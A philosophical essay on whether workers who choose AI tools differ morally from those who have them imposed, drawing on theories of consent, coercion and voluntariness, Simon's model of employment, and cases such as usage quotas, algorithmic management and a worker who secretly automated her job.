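# Workers Choosing AI Tools and Employers Imposing Them: Whether the Difference Matters Morally

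## What it means to choose an AI tool or have it imposed

Some workers start using an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot for their job before anyone asks them to. Others have employers who require them to use one and count how often they do. Still others never open an AI program at work, but their employers use AI software to monitor their calls, plan their shifts or grade their output. The moral question is whether having a tool imposed on her gives a worker a complaint that a colleague who chose the same tool lacks.

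Many people think a worker has grounds to object when her employer imposes an AI tool. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles by the American union federation AFL-CIO, insists that technological change must never be "shoved down the throats of a workforce" and calls for employers to get opt-in consent before they collect data on workers. Employers told O'Halloran (2026), for *Can workers refuse to use AI on religious grounds?*, that more of their staff now refuse AI on moral grounds, and the law firm Stinson describes employees who ask for exemptions for reasons of faith, ethics and the environment. Arnet (2026), writing about monitoring software, compares an employer's restrictions with a government's and says that heavier impositions need stronger justification. In the interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), seven IT workers expected to keep or gain autonomy because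 they would control the AI and fit it to their needs, while half of the healthcare workers expected to lose some autonomy to AI that made decisions on their behalf. These were predictions by a handful of people, but they suggest that control over a tool matters to workers separately from how good the tool is.

The distinction appeals partly because choice seems to settle who should bear the losses. If a program garbles a contract, the loss seems to fall on the translator if she picked the program, and on her agency if it made her use it. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, defends a principle of this kind, that it is right to hold people responsible for their choices only if they made those choices voluntarily. But "voluntarily" can mean several things, and choices at work are often voluntary in one sense but not in another.

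### Four questions inside the word "voluntary"

Calling a tool voluntary can mean that the worker selected it. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that encourage staff to find widely available tools for themselves, companies that steer them towards products the IT department has approved, and companies that build their own. Whoever picks the tool also picks, knowingly or not, where the data goes and which functions run. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2026 podcast *Reimagining the future of work*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl points out that most businesses buy their AI systems ready-made, and that some may leave intrusive features on because they do not know about them.

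An employer can select a tool and still let each employee decide whether to use it. Vehring, Riemer and Klein (2011), in *Don't Pressure Me!*, studied a German financial company that took this approach when it introduced a messaging system that also showed who was at their desk. Management called adoption voluntary. The researchers call that claim "espoused voluntariness" and distinguish it from "perceived voluntariness", meaning how free the employees felt, which pressure from colleagues can reduce as much as an order from management can. A messaging system is of little use until the whole team is on it, so each person who freely joins makes it harder for the rest to stay off. Tsai, Compeau and Meister (2017), in *Voluntary Use of Information Technology*, add a third kind, "realizable voluntariness", which they think earlier research had neglected. The term fits a familiar situation in which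 a manager sincerely means a tool to be optional and the worker believes her, but the worker still needs the tool because it contains the only template for the monthly report.

Choice also depends on the consequences of refusing. There may be none, or the worker may face a cooler relationship with her manager, a missed bonus, a fine, dismissal or, if she is self-employed, work that no longer pays. The consequences of refusing are the easiest of these matters for an outsider to check, and the terms used from here on are based on them. *Voluntary use* is use of a tool that the worker could decline without a serious penalty. *Imposed use* is use of a tool that the employer requires, with a penalty for refusing. A *usage mandate* is an employer's rule that staff must use an AI tool, often with a measured minimum.

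Not knowing enough about a tool can undermine a worker's choice to use it, even if the choice looks free in every other respect. The AFL-CIO complains that AI systems monitor and evaluate workers, often without their knowledge, and a worker cannot weigh a feature she has never heard of. The consequences of accepting a tool can also be as unclear as those of refusing it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68 per cent chance of earning trust, compared with 24 per cent for those who had. The penalty appeared even in workplaces that encourage AI, so a worker may take up an encouraged tool without knowing one of its main disadvantages.

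### Consent, coercion and voluntariness

Consent is an act by which a person permits what would otherwise wrong her. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing other people from duties they owe her. Philosophers still debate how informed, free and competent she must be for her consent to do this. A worker who agrees to let her employer record her screen keeps her right to privacy but makes an exception to it. If the employer got her signature through a grave enough threat, she has not validly consented to the recording.

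Ordinary employment falls between these extremes. In *Consent in Contracts of Employment*, Niezna and Davidov (2023) place workers' consent on a continuum from free, enthusiastic choice to duress. They do not believe anyone can draw a clear line along it for regular jobs, because almost every employee needs the wage. They also accept that employers may decide some matters alone, a power called the managerial prerogative. This complicates the complaint about imposed tools, because if the choice of software falls within that prerogative, employers do not need workers' consent, and imposing a tool without it does not deprive workers of anything they are owed.

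Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer proposes to make her better off if she accepts. Telling them apart requires a baseline, an account of how she would otherwise have fared. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. A firm that creates a new bonus for staff who use its AI assistant is making an offer. Suppose that five years later everyone counts the bonus as part of normal pay. The same rule is now a threat by Nozick's first baseline, because staff who refuse to use the assistant would lose part of their normal pay.

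Philosophers disagree about whether a threat must be illegitimate to be coercive. On a *moralised* view it must, so "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not. Whether a mandate to use an AI tool is coercive then depends on whether using the tool is among the worker's duties, which is what she and her employer dispute. Defenders of a *non-moralised* view avoid this problem by counting legitimate threats as coercive too, such as a police officer's order to drop a gun. They can call a mandate coercive, but they still have to ask whether it is wrong.

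*Voluntariness*, in Olsaretti's sense, depends on why a person acts. She acts non-voluntarily if she does something because she has no *acceptable alternative*, meaning another option that meets an objective standard of a decent life. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two examples that Olsaretti uses to distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy is not free to leave her city, which has a fence that no one can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and would stay anyway. An employee who is required to use an AI tool but would have used it regardless resembles Wendy.

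Because the account depends on a person's reasons for choosing, it also depends on her beliefs. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She acts non-voluntarily because she thinks she will die if she refuses. A worker who wrongly believes she would lose her job by declining the chatbot is in the same position, and her employer could fix that by telling her the truth. Colburn would also limit unacceptable options to those that seriously harm the person choosing or people whose well-being she treats as her own. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options should count too. They could therefore disagree about whether a nurse acts voluntarily when she uses a tool she distrusts only because refusing would leave strangers waiting in pain.

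A choice can pass all these tests and still not permit many of its consequences. Manson observes in *The Scope of Consent* that permission always has limits. Someone who lends a friend her camera has not lent her car, or lent the camera to anyone else. Even broad consent is limited. A donor to a biobank, a store of human samples for medical research, can permit studies that no one has yet designed without allowing the bank to sell her data or pass it to insurers. By the same reasoning, a worker who freely opts in to an AI assistant permits the processing of her queries, but her employer would need further permission to use them in deciding whom to dismiss. She also cannot waive what is owed to other people, such as a client whose medical file she pastes into a chatbot.

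A person can still give valid consent without knowing every fact. A patient who consents to a blood test need not know where the syringe was made. Manson denies that later regret cancels consent. Suppose a worker chooses a chatbot, and after two years of using it her own writing gets worse. She may have good reason to wish she had never started, but it does not follow that anyone went beyond what she permitted.

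### Tools that workers use and software that employers use on them

So far the worker has been the one using the AI tool, but with much workplace AI she is not. When Adams-Prassl began to study platform work, such as ride-hailing and delivery, he noticed that software was taking over the managers' jobs of hiring, daily supervision and firing. Software that assigns, monitors, scores or disciplines workers is called *algorithmic management*, and he now finds it in warehouses and professional firms alike.

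The difference affects how a worker can refuse. She can decline to type into a chatbot, but a program that scores her runs whatever she does, so she can only object, behave differently or leave. She does not use the program, so it makes no sense to ask whether her use is voluntary. One can still ask whether she consented to being scored and whether she had an acceptable alternative to the job. Likewise, an applicant may write her CV without AI and still have an algorithm process it. The blind and low-vision job seekers interviewed for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) made roughly the same distinction between AI they actively chose and embedded systems they could not avoid.

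The same product can be both a tool that a worker uses and a tool that her employer uses on her. For example, a chatbot might draft her letters and also report her activity to a manager, and she may have chosen it only for the drafting.

### Six cases

The arguments in later sections need something fixed to work on, and six cases will serve.

The *subscriber* pays for a chatbot herself and uses it to draft reports. Nobody suggested it, and her employer may not know, in which case this is *unsanctioned use*, the use of AI for work without the employer's knowledge or permission. The *optional-tool worker* has an AI assistant from her company that she may ignore, but it logs every query she makes. The *quota worker* must submit a minimum number of queries each month. Her case is modelled on a Chinese medical-device company described in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The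 company required 200 queries a month and gave workers who missed the quota a warning, then a fine of about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The *translator* is freelance, so no employer gives her orders. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) sorts the AI policies of freelancers' clients into five kinds, from no use at all to full automation. Her clients have no policy, but they pay rates that assume a machine has done the first draft, and she cannot live on those rates if she works unaided. The *call-centre worker* never operates the software that scores her calls. The *banned-tool worker* is dyslexic and wants to use a chatbot that had halved the time she spends on email, but her employer forbids it. Bans of this sort have begun to appear. Tangermann mentions the head of a recruiting company who prohibited AI-generated text in internal messages after receiving too much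 of it.

| Case | Who selects the tool | Who decides on its use | What refusal costs | What she may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | She does | She does | Nothing | Where her data goes; how managers judge AI-assisted work |
| Optional-tool worker | Employer | She does | Nothing that anyone has announced | Who reads the log |
| Quota worker | Employer | Employer | A warning, then a fine | Whether anyone reads her queries |
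| Translator | She does | She does, at rates that assume it | A living income | How much further rates will fall |
| Call-centre worker | Employer | Employer | Her job, since she can refuse only by leaving | What the score measures |
| Banned-tool worker | Employer, by excluding hers | Employer | Discipline, if she defies the ban | Why the ban exists |

The translator is the first case that makes it hard to rank these workers from free choice to compulsion. Without her, the subscriber would be at the free end, with the optional-tool worker close by, the quota worker much further along and the call-centre worker at the far end. No one commands the translator, so if the ranking depends on who decides, she belongs beside the subscriber. If it depends on what happens to those who refuse, she is less free than the quota worker, because she would lose her livelihood, whereas the quota worker, though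 under a direct order, could pay the fine every month and carry on. Whether anybody coerces the translator is also disputed. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think coercion takes a person or group and not mere circumstances. Joel Feinberg held that an offer can coerce someone whose only other option is unacceptable, even if the person making it did not create her predicament. David Zimmerman required that the person making the offer actively keep her from something better, and none of the translator's clients does that.

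The call-centre worker fits the far end of the scale only loosely, because she is not compelled to use anything, though she has no say over what others do to her. The banned-tool worker does not fit on a scale of imposed tools at all, although her employer has overruled her as completely as the quota worker's has. Her case therefore helps test what might be wrong with imposing a tool. If it is wrong because it overrides the worker's judgement about how to do her job, a ban wrongs her in the same way. If it is wrong because of what the tool does to people, she may have no complaint, or a quite different one about the help she has lost.

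Niezna and Davidov faced a similar problem. The legal scholar Judy Fudge had criticised writers on forced labour for treating control, coercion, exploitation and poor conditions as a single continuum, and Niezna and Davidov limited their own continuum to consent. A ranking of the six cases also needs a single measure, either what the worker stands to lose by refusing or how much say the worker has in the decision.

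There are four views on what matters morally when workers choose an AI tool or have one imposed on them. One is that people who take a job agree to use the tools their employer reasonably provides, so an imposed tool needs no separate consent. Another is that a worker's choice matters only if she could have afforded to refuse. A third, more political view is that whether workers together have a real say over the technology in their workplace matters much more than whether any one of them agrees to it. The fourth is that a tool should be judged by its effects on workers and everyone else, and that who chose it matters only to the extent that the choice changes those effects.

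## The view that accepting a job includes accepting the employer's tools

A bookkeeper who joins a firm does not expect a vote on its accounting software. She uses the program the firm has, and if it buys a different one next year, she learns it. On the contract view, the same is true of AI tools, because when she took the job she also accepted the tools her employer would reasonably choose later.

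### Why anyone agrees to take orders

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon worked out when a rational person would accept an employer's authority. He compared a sales contract, which fixes the task and the price in advance, with an employment contract, which fixes a wage and a range of acceptable tasks and lets the employer pick from that range later, when it is clearer what needs doing.

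In a simplified version of the model, V(x) is what task x is worth to the employer, C(x) is its burden on the worker in effort and dislike, and w is the wage. The employer gains V(x) − w and the worker gains w − C(x). An employment contract suits both if the employer cannot yet tell which task will be worth most, and the worker either does not much mind which one she gets or earns enough extra to make up for those she minds.

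Suppose an office will need a worker either to write reports or to check reports drafted by AI, and the two are equally likely. The task it turns out to need will be worth $300 a day, and the other task will be worth $200. Writing costs the worker $100 a day and checking costs her $110. If she and the employer agree on writing in advance, the work is worth $250 a day on average, which leaves $150 to divide after her costs. If the employer waits to see which task is needed and then chooses, the work is worth $300 and her average cost is $105, which leaves $195. With a suitable wage, both are better off if she agrees to do whichever task the employer chooses.

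The same sums show why she would limit the orders she accepts. A third task might be wearing a microphone all day to produce training data for the AI, which is worth $310 to the employer and costs her $400. An employer who pays a fixed wage would order it every day, because $310 is more than $300, for a joint loss of $90 each time. She would want over $400 a day to run that risk and he would not pay it, so they leave the microphone out of the contract. The authority that Simon's worker accepts is therefore limited from the start, and a dispute about an AI tool becomes a dispute about whether that authority covers the tool.

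Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, reworked the comparison for an employer and a worker who each know only their own side of these sums. In his model, the two contracts differ mainly in what happens when the parties fail to agree. A contractor can decline a request she dislikes, and no work takes place, whereas an employee must carry out an order she dislikes unless she can bargain her way out of it. Raith doubts that excluding unpleasant tasks in advance is usually worthwhile, since pay can rise with the burden, as it does for overtime. He also finds that when workers have no savings to pay upfront for a job, an employer may prefer employment even though contracting would produce more in total, because employment lets him hold wages close to the amount that would just compensate the worker for doing the work. This is a problem for the contract view, because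 it means that an employer's wish for authority over tools does not prove that both sides gain from it.

Some economists deny that employers have any such authority. *Authority and Hierarchy* recounts Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's argument that a manager who fires an employee is doing the same thing as a shopper who "fires" his grocer. If they were right, an employer who told workers to use a chatbot would be making a proposal and would not be imposing anything. Raith answers that a contractor who refuses has only declined to trade, whereas an employee who disobeys breaks an agreement and stands to lose what the relationship is worth to her. His reply fits the contract view better than the grocer comparison does, because that view depends on an agreement that the employee can break.

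### Ownership, liability and coordination

The employer usually owns the computers, the client files and the software licences, and owners normally decide how others may use their property. Nozick's *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), contains a well-known defence of this idea. Someone lends a bus to a group for a year, and they come to depend on it heavily. When the owner comes back for it, they claim a say in its use because the decision affects them so much. Nozick rejects this claim, even if they kept the bus in good repair. By the same argument, staff whose corrections have improved an AI system over several years have no say in how the company uses it next. Nozick adds that someone with the right to decide may still have reason to consider the people affected.

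Ownership supports a ban on tools better than a requirement to use them. The owner of a bus can keep people off it, but owning it does not entitle him to make anyone drive it. Similarly, an employer who owns a chatbot can require a worker to use it only if she has agreed to do the work he assigns.

Liability gives the employer a further reason to control tools. In many legal systems an employer must pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, so if a chatbot invents a clause in a contract, the client can sue the firm. Nozick makes a related point about commercial losses, noting that workers who built the Edsel, a car on which Ford lost heavily, did not hand back part of their wages. He suggests that people who want control of an enterprise should invest in it and share its risks. But employees also bear some risks of a new tool, such as losing their skills or jobs. And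 a nurse who could lose her licence over a bad decision is herself liable, so by this reasoning she has a claim to decide whether to rely on the software.

The argument from coordination is that colleagues depend on each other's work. If a support team keeps its case notes in an AI system and one member refuses to use it, someone else has to type up her notes. Raith finds that employment has an advantage over separate deals when each person's output depends on everybody else's, since a contractor whose part is essential can hold out for a higher price. This dependence is a good reason to require a shared system, but a poor reason to require a certain number of chatbot queries from each person, because nobody else's work depends on how many queries a colleague makes.

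### "Use it or leave"

A worker might object that she accepted these terms only because she needed the wage. Nozick argues that limited options do not by themselves make a choice involuntary. On his view, a choice limited by nature is still voluntary, as when someone walks but would rather fly unaided. When other people limit the options, whether the choice is voluntary depends on whether they had the right to act as they did.

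Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who want to marry and who all rank one another in the same order. The two at the top choose each other, which removes the next pair's favourite options, and so on down the list. The last two can marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the others, but Nozick says they marry voluntarily, because everyone above them only exercised a right to choose. He applies the same argument to a worker who must take a job or starve. She too chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed her options acted within their rights.

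The same argument applies when an employer tells a worker to use a chatbot or leave. She would rather keep her job without the chatbot, but that requires his agreement, and he refuses. If he and other employers are acting within their right to set the terms on which they employ people, she stays and uses the tool voluntarily, even if every alternative is much worse. That changes if he has broken a promise about how she would work, lied about what the tool records, or withheld wages she had already earned. Olsaretti and the philosopher G. A. Cohen reject the argument because they think a person can be forced by choices that others had every right to make.

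Nozick also expects the labour market to accommodate workers who object to an employer's tools. Workers already give up pay for interesting tasks or less stress, and those who care most about working without AI could do the same. If a team is just as productive without the tool, competition for staff gives its employer a reason to drop it. This is plausible for someone with several job offers, but less so where a whole workplace uses one system and the employer cannot easily make a different arrangement for each person.

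The political economist Michael Munger, writing for the American Institute for Economic Research, defends such bargains without calling them fully voluntary. He calls an exchange "euvoluntary" only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that neither side would be harmed if the deal fell through. A peasant who sells a cornea to save his daughter doesn't meet that condition, but Munger still opposes stopping him because that would leave his daughter dying. A reply in Liberty Matters' *Ideal Voluntariness* accepts that people who yield to their circumstances choose the best option they have, but denies that this makes the result just. Munger's argument also applies less directly to employers who require AI tools. Banning the cornea sale takes away the peasant's only source of money, but if such requirements were banned, a worker would lose her job only if her employer would rather lose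 her than employ her without the tool.

### A bonus for using AI and a fine for not using it

Whether "use it or leave" is a threat depends on what would otherwise have happened, and the same is true of smaller penalties. Suppose a company pays staff who use its AI assistant $3,000 a month and staff who do not $2,940. The 2 per cent gap is about the size of the quota worker's fine. The company could have arrived at these figures in four ways.

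| Pay before the rule | New rule | Pay if she uses AI | Pay if she refuses | Judged against her normal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,940 | $60 bonus for use | $3,000 | $2,940 | Offer |
| $3,000 | $60 fine for non-use | $3,000 | $2,940 | Threat |
| $3,000 | Basic pay falls to $2,940, with a $60 bonus for use | $3,000 | $2,940 | Threat |
| $2,940 | Basic pay rises to $3,000, with a $60 fine for non-use | $3,000 | $2,940 | Offer |

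Calling a payment a "bonus" or a "fine" does not settle whether it is a threat. In the third row, the company takes $60 from everyone and returns it to those who comply, which makes the bonus a threat. In the fourth, a worker who pays the fine still earns what she always earned. Someone hired after the rule began has no earlier pay at the company for comparison, so the same fine does not take away anything she was used to having.

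The other baseline is what the employer morally owes her. If her contract promises $3,000 for work that does not include using the assistant, the fine takes money that is hers. If using the assistant is among her duties, the employer may not owe her full pay when she refuses, and the fine then leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be. A defender of the contract view will want to use this baseline, but it assumes an answer to whether using the assistant is among her duties, as the moralised view of coercion does.

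Sometimes the two baselines conflict. Kiener retells Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes not to if the slave does as he asks. Compared with a normal day this is an offer, but compared with what morality requires it is a threat. Nozick's rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. Similarly, a firm might routinely fail to pay overtime and then promise to pay it to anyone who adopts the AI assistant. The staff would prefer to receive the money they earned without that condition, so by Nozick's rule the firm is threatening them. Critics object to letting the recipient's preference settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer thinks that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at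 issue. That seems right here, since comparing the proposal with a worker's normal pay helps us judge how much pressure she feels, while comparing it with what her employer owes her helps us judge whether he may apply that pressure.

### Orders that the worker could not have foreseen

Most people now working took their jobs before employers had chatbots to give them. Simon's model was designed for this kind of uncertainty, and a defender can say that a worker who accepts unspecified future tasks also accepts unspecified future tools. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, considers leaving terms open a defect of at-will employment, in which either side may end the job at any time. Contract law normally expects the parties to settle the terms of their exchange at the start, but an at-will employee in effect lets her employer choose them later. It is hard to say what she agreed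 to if her consent covers anything he may choose, but if her consent has limits, some new tools may fall outside them.

Leaving a job is also harder than turning it down. Raith assumes that workers compete for a job, but that the one who gets it then builds up knowledge with the employer that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it. The economists Baudry and Tinel note that an employee's specific skills can also shift power towards her and reduce the employer's authority. A new AI tool may shift power towards the employer if it makes those skills easy to replace. Her freedom to refuse the job ten years ago is therefore weak evidence that she accepts the tool today. The contract view is most convincing for tools that an applicant could have expected, such as a better spellchecker, and much less convincing for software that infers her mood from her voice.

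A tool may also change the occupation itself. An agency might hire a translator to translate and later ask her to correct machine output all day. Her job title and hours stay the same, but she may have accepted the salary partly because she enjoyed finding the right sentence. In Simon's terms, C(x) has risen and w has not. The agency may have good commercial reasons to reorganise the work, and the contract view does not oblige it to preserve her profession for her sake. But her agreement to the old job does not show that she agreed to the new one. The agency owes her new terms, or at least notice and a chance to leave without penalty.

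On this view, the strength of a worker's conscientious objection to a tool depends on its grounds. Suppose a hospital tells a nurse to follow a triage program that she has good reason to think is dangerous. She has no duty to obey, because permission to endanger patients was never hers to give in a contract. An office worker who objects to the energy that AI consumes is in a weaker position. She may refuse, but her employer may then give the work to somebody else, and on Nozick's account this violates none of her rights. The employer might still accommodate her if a colleague is happy to swap tasks. Religious objections fall somewhere between the two if a society recognises a right to accommodation that workers keep when they sign a contract.

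### Must a worker disclose the tools she uses?

An employer's right to choose the tools does not stop workers from choosing their own when the employer has not made a choice. Employers leave most details of method to their staff, so a worker whose employer has no policy on chatbots disobeys no one when she uses her own subscription to tidy her sentences. She does wrong if she pastes confidential files into her own account, since the files are not hers to share and her employer will have to answer for a leak. She also does wrong if she defies a reasonable ban. The contract view therefore condemns some unsanctioned use, but not merely because the worker lacked permission.

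A harder case comes from a question posted in June 2017 on The Workplace, a Stack Exchange website. Quartz's *Is it unethical for me to not tell my employer I've automated* reports that an anonymous programmer, whose job had turned out to be data entry, wrote a program that did in about ten minutes what used to take a predecessor a month. For six months the programmer had worked an hour or two a week for full-time pay, at home with a young son, and had inserted a few errors to make the output look like a person's work. Quinn (2018), in *Automating Her Own Job*, turned the post into a teaching case and named the programmer Eve.

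Eve's errors are the easiest part to judge, because they made the product worse and analysts spent time checking it. The user who wrote the most popular answer on the website saw nothing wrong with the automation but called the errors unethical. Eve's weekly progress reports were also misleading, since she used them to make a few minutes' work look like a week's.

It is less obvious whether she would have had to speak up if she had done neither. "You don't sell time! You sell results!" the same user told her. This is Simon's distinction, and it makes Eve's arrangement a sales contract. A freelancer who sells processed spreadsheets owes her client spreadsheets, and how long they take is her own business. One commenter had been paid by the page to build web pages, and his client was annoyed to learn that he had automated them, though on the contract view the client had no grounds for complaint.

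But Eve was an employee. Quinn points out that she drew a salary and filed no time sheets, so she was not strictly selling hours. She was still selling her availability, which allowed her employer to give her other work, and he could not do that while he believed she was busy. The contract view therefore implies that she should have told him the work now took an hour or two a week.

Eve feared that her employer would take her program and fire her, and other workers' experiences suggest that this fear was reasonable. Brian Merchant's 2018 *Atlantic* report, *The Coders Programming Themselves Out of a Job*, describes several people who automated their own work. One said that his company took his program, gave it to a replacement and fired him. Another, Todd Hilehoffer, told his bosses, who were impressed but had no other work for him. He was idle for six to nine months and then was promoted.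 Business Insider quotes a programmer who disclosed his automation, moved to a department that suited him better and later escaped a round of layoffs. These are the workers' own accounts, several of them anonymous, and they cannot show how often disclosure goes badly. Big Think's *Is it ethical to get paid for 40 hours a week* quotes the writer John C. Havens, who thinks Eve did nothing unethical and says that employers seldom agonise in the same way.

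Havens points to an imbalance in the contract view, but that imbalance does not justify deception. Neither Eve nor her employer foresaw the program when they agreed on her salary. If the old agreement covers unforeseen tools, the employer may introduce them without asking and may also claim the time that Eve's program saves. If unforeseen tools call for new terms, a worker faced with a new AI system can ask for them, and Eve can ask for terms such as shorter hours or a share of the savings before she hands over her program. A defender of the view should apply the same rule whether the employer or a worker introduces the tool. Ownership of the code is a separate matter. Merchant notes that most employment contracts assign to the employer what staff develop on company time, which would cover a script that Eve wrote during work hours but perhaps not one that she wrote in the evenings.

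### The cases that test the view most

The *quota worker* may have to use her company's AI even if the target of 200 queries a month is silly. She agreed to let her employer choose among tasks, and some of his choices will be bad. Nozick mentions that orchestral players put up with conductors' capricious orders without feeling inferior. The fine is harder to defend, because she can agree to follow instructions without agreeing to pay for each lapse. Unless her terms allowed deductions, she can object to losing the wages.

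The call-centre worker accepted supervision when she took her job, and supervisors have long listened to calls. If the software only does more of the same, she has little to object to under the contract view. But she does not know what her score measures, and she cannot have agreed to have her accent or mood assessed if nobody told her about it. Her employer needs at least to explain the system before he relies on her consent.

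The employer's authority is at its strongest in the case of the *banned-tool worker*, because he can keep outside software off his machines and would be responsible for any leak. She has no right to overrule him just because the chatbot halves the time she spends on email. But if he owes her adjustments for dyslexia, that duty limits what he may reasonably forbid, and he should look for a safe version of the tool. She should ask for one rather than use the chatbot in secret.

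The translator has no employer and has not accepted anyone's authority. Each client is entitled to offer a low rate and to take the work elsewhere if she declines. On Nozick's account she uses machine translation voluntarily and has no complaint against any of them, even though she could not make a living without it.

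## The view that a choice counts only where refusal is affordable

People who think a choice counts only where refusal is affordable would reject Nozick's verdict on the translator. She would lose her livelihood if she refused the software, so they do not think that using it shows she accepts it, or that she should bear its burdens merely because she "chose" it.

Olsaretti has worked out this position most fully. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reports Olsaretti's example of an unacceptable option, which is one that would leave someone without basic needs such as food or shelter. Strongly disliking an option does not make it unacceptable. Colburn imagines a party guest who considers champagne the only acceptable drink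 but still drinks it voluntarily. Likewise, a copywriter may put up with an AI mandate because she thinks every other agency in town is beneath her. If one of them would give her a decent living, she stays voluntarily.

### An employer can be within his rights and still force someone

Cohen objected that Nozick's account gives an absurd result for a man whom a court has justly sent to prison. The judge and the guards all act within their rights, so by Nozick's rule nobody forces the man to stay in his cell. But they do force him, and the justice of his sentence explains why they may. In the same way, an employer might be entitled to require his staff to use a chatbot and still be forcing some of them to use it.

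*Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, Hirose's review of Olsaretti's 2004 book, sets out Nozick's argument in three steps. An employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights. If he does not infringe her rights, he does not make her unfree, and if she is not unfree, she acts voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects the last step. Like Daisy in her desert city, a worker whom nobody prevents from quitting may still stay only because she would otherwise go hungry. The objection is strong because Olsaretti can accept everything Nozick says about rights and freedom and still reject his conclusion about voluntariness.

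The consequences of a non-voluntary agreement are less clear. Bornschein argues that if libertarians adopted her definition and kept their principle that only voluntary agreements bind, no court could enforce a contract that someone signed out of desperation. Very poor people would then find it hard to borrow or trade, since nobody could rely on their promises. A union contract that obliged a desperate worker to pay dues would be unenforceable too, even if it had raised her wages. He also points out that an at-will employee can quit any day, so her employer never holds her to an obligation to work, and firing her only withholds a benefit.

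These are good reasons not to treat every non-voluntary agreement as void. But someone who objects to an AI mandate can draw a narrower conclusion from Olsaretti's account, which ties voluntariness to responsibility for the bad consequences of a choice. Suppose a junior lawyer accepts a drafting tool because she cannot afford to lose her job, and three years later she still hasn't learned to draft. Her contract was valid throughout, so she owed the firm work and the firm owed her pay. But the firm cannot dismiss her complaint by saying that she agreed to the tool.

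### What she believes about her options

Colburn compares the bank manager who was fooled by an empty gun with a second manager, Grace, who faces a loaded gun but believes it is empty, and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Grace has no acceptable alternative, but that is not why she opens the safe, so she acts voluntarily. Similarly, an employee acts voluntarily if she uses an AI assistant because she enjoys it and never learns that her firm would have dismissed her for refusing. A harsh policy therefore does not make every employee's use of a tool non-voluntary.

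In her reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepts that beliefs matter but asks whether all kinds of belief should count. A mistake about the facts clearly can count, as in the empty gun case, but a mistake about the standard cannot, since otherwise the champagne drinker would be acting non-voluntarily.

Colburn also thinks it makes no difference if the mistake is her own fault. A worker who ignored three emails describing the tool as optional may deserve criticism for that, but if she sincerely believes that refusing would ruin her, she uses it non-voluntarily. This is awkward for an honest employer, who cannot make a tool voluntary just by announcing that it is, because his staff also have to hear and believe him. It seems unfair to hold him responsible for the consequences of emails she ignored, and Colburn's separate criticism of her carelessness may not remove that unfairness.

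Colburn and Olsaretti still disagree about options that are wrong rather than harmful. In Colburn's example, Carlos takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. If Carlos could also grow coca for the drug trade in safe conditions, but refuses on principle, Colburn says that he takes the farm job voluntarily. His reasons are that Carlos had a safe alternative and that we could not otherwise praise him for turning it down. A different case supports Olsaretti. If a worker's only offer from a firm without an AI mandate is to write fake medical reviews, it would be strange for her present employer to cite that offer as proof that she was free to leave. Colburn can partly accommodate this, because he allows that there may be other reasons to improve someone's conditions even when her choice was voluntary.

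### Where acceptable ends

The economist Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, attacks the view's central definition. He says that any option a person has taken was evidently acceptable to her. This is little more than a play on words, since Olsaretti calls an option "unacceptable" when it falls below a standard, and people do take such options when they must. His other objections are harder to answer. Options range from very good to very bad with no natural break, and an income considered barely adequate in a rich country may be many times the income considered barely adequate in a poor one. He argues that anyone who divides the scale into acceptable and unacceptable therefore has to pick a point arbitrarily.

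De Jasay adds that if an offer can be so good that it forces someone to take it, then a slightly less good offer must nearly force her, and so on, until people choose voluntarily only between options they like equally. Colburn's version of the account avoids this result because he judges each option on its own merits, so a decent job does not become unacceptable when someone else offers twice the salary. A company that offers staff a huge bonus for using its AI system therefore does not force them to use it, as long as their ordinary pay supports a decent life.

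The view still has to draw an arbitrary line between workers who can afford to refuse and workers who can't. A rule that treats one worker as fully free and another, with $50 less in the bank, as wholly unfree is hard to defend. People do often draw lines on continuous scales, as when a doctor diagnoses high blood pressure, and the clear cases on either side stay clear. In *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (1989), the philosopher Douglas Ehring argues that freedom and coercion come in degrees in cases like these. On his view, workers are less free than others when they sell their labour, but there is no definite answer to whether anyone forces them to.

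One of Ehring's examples shows how an exit can be real but poor. Suppose a prisoner's life in prison is worth 10 on some scale of well-being. He may instead work outside for six months, after which he has a 5 per cent chance of permanent release, worth 50, and a 95 per cent chance of going back inside, worth 5. The programme is worth 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25 on average, which is not terrible, and he is free to join it. Yet he is not free to leave prison for good, because that depends largely on a lottery. A worker who quits over an AI mandate may have the same kind of exit if her next employer is likely to impose one within the year.

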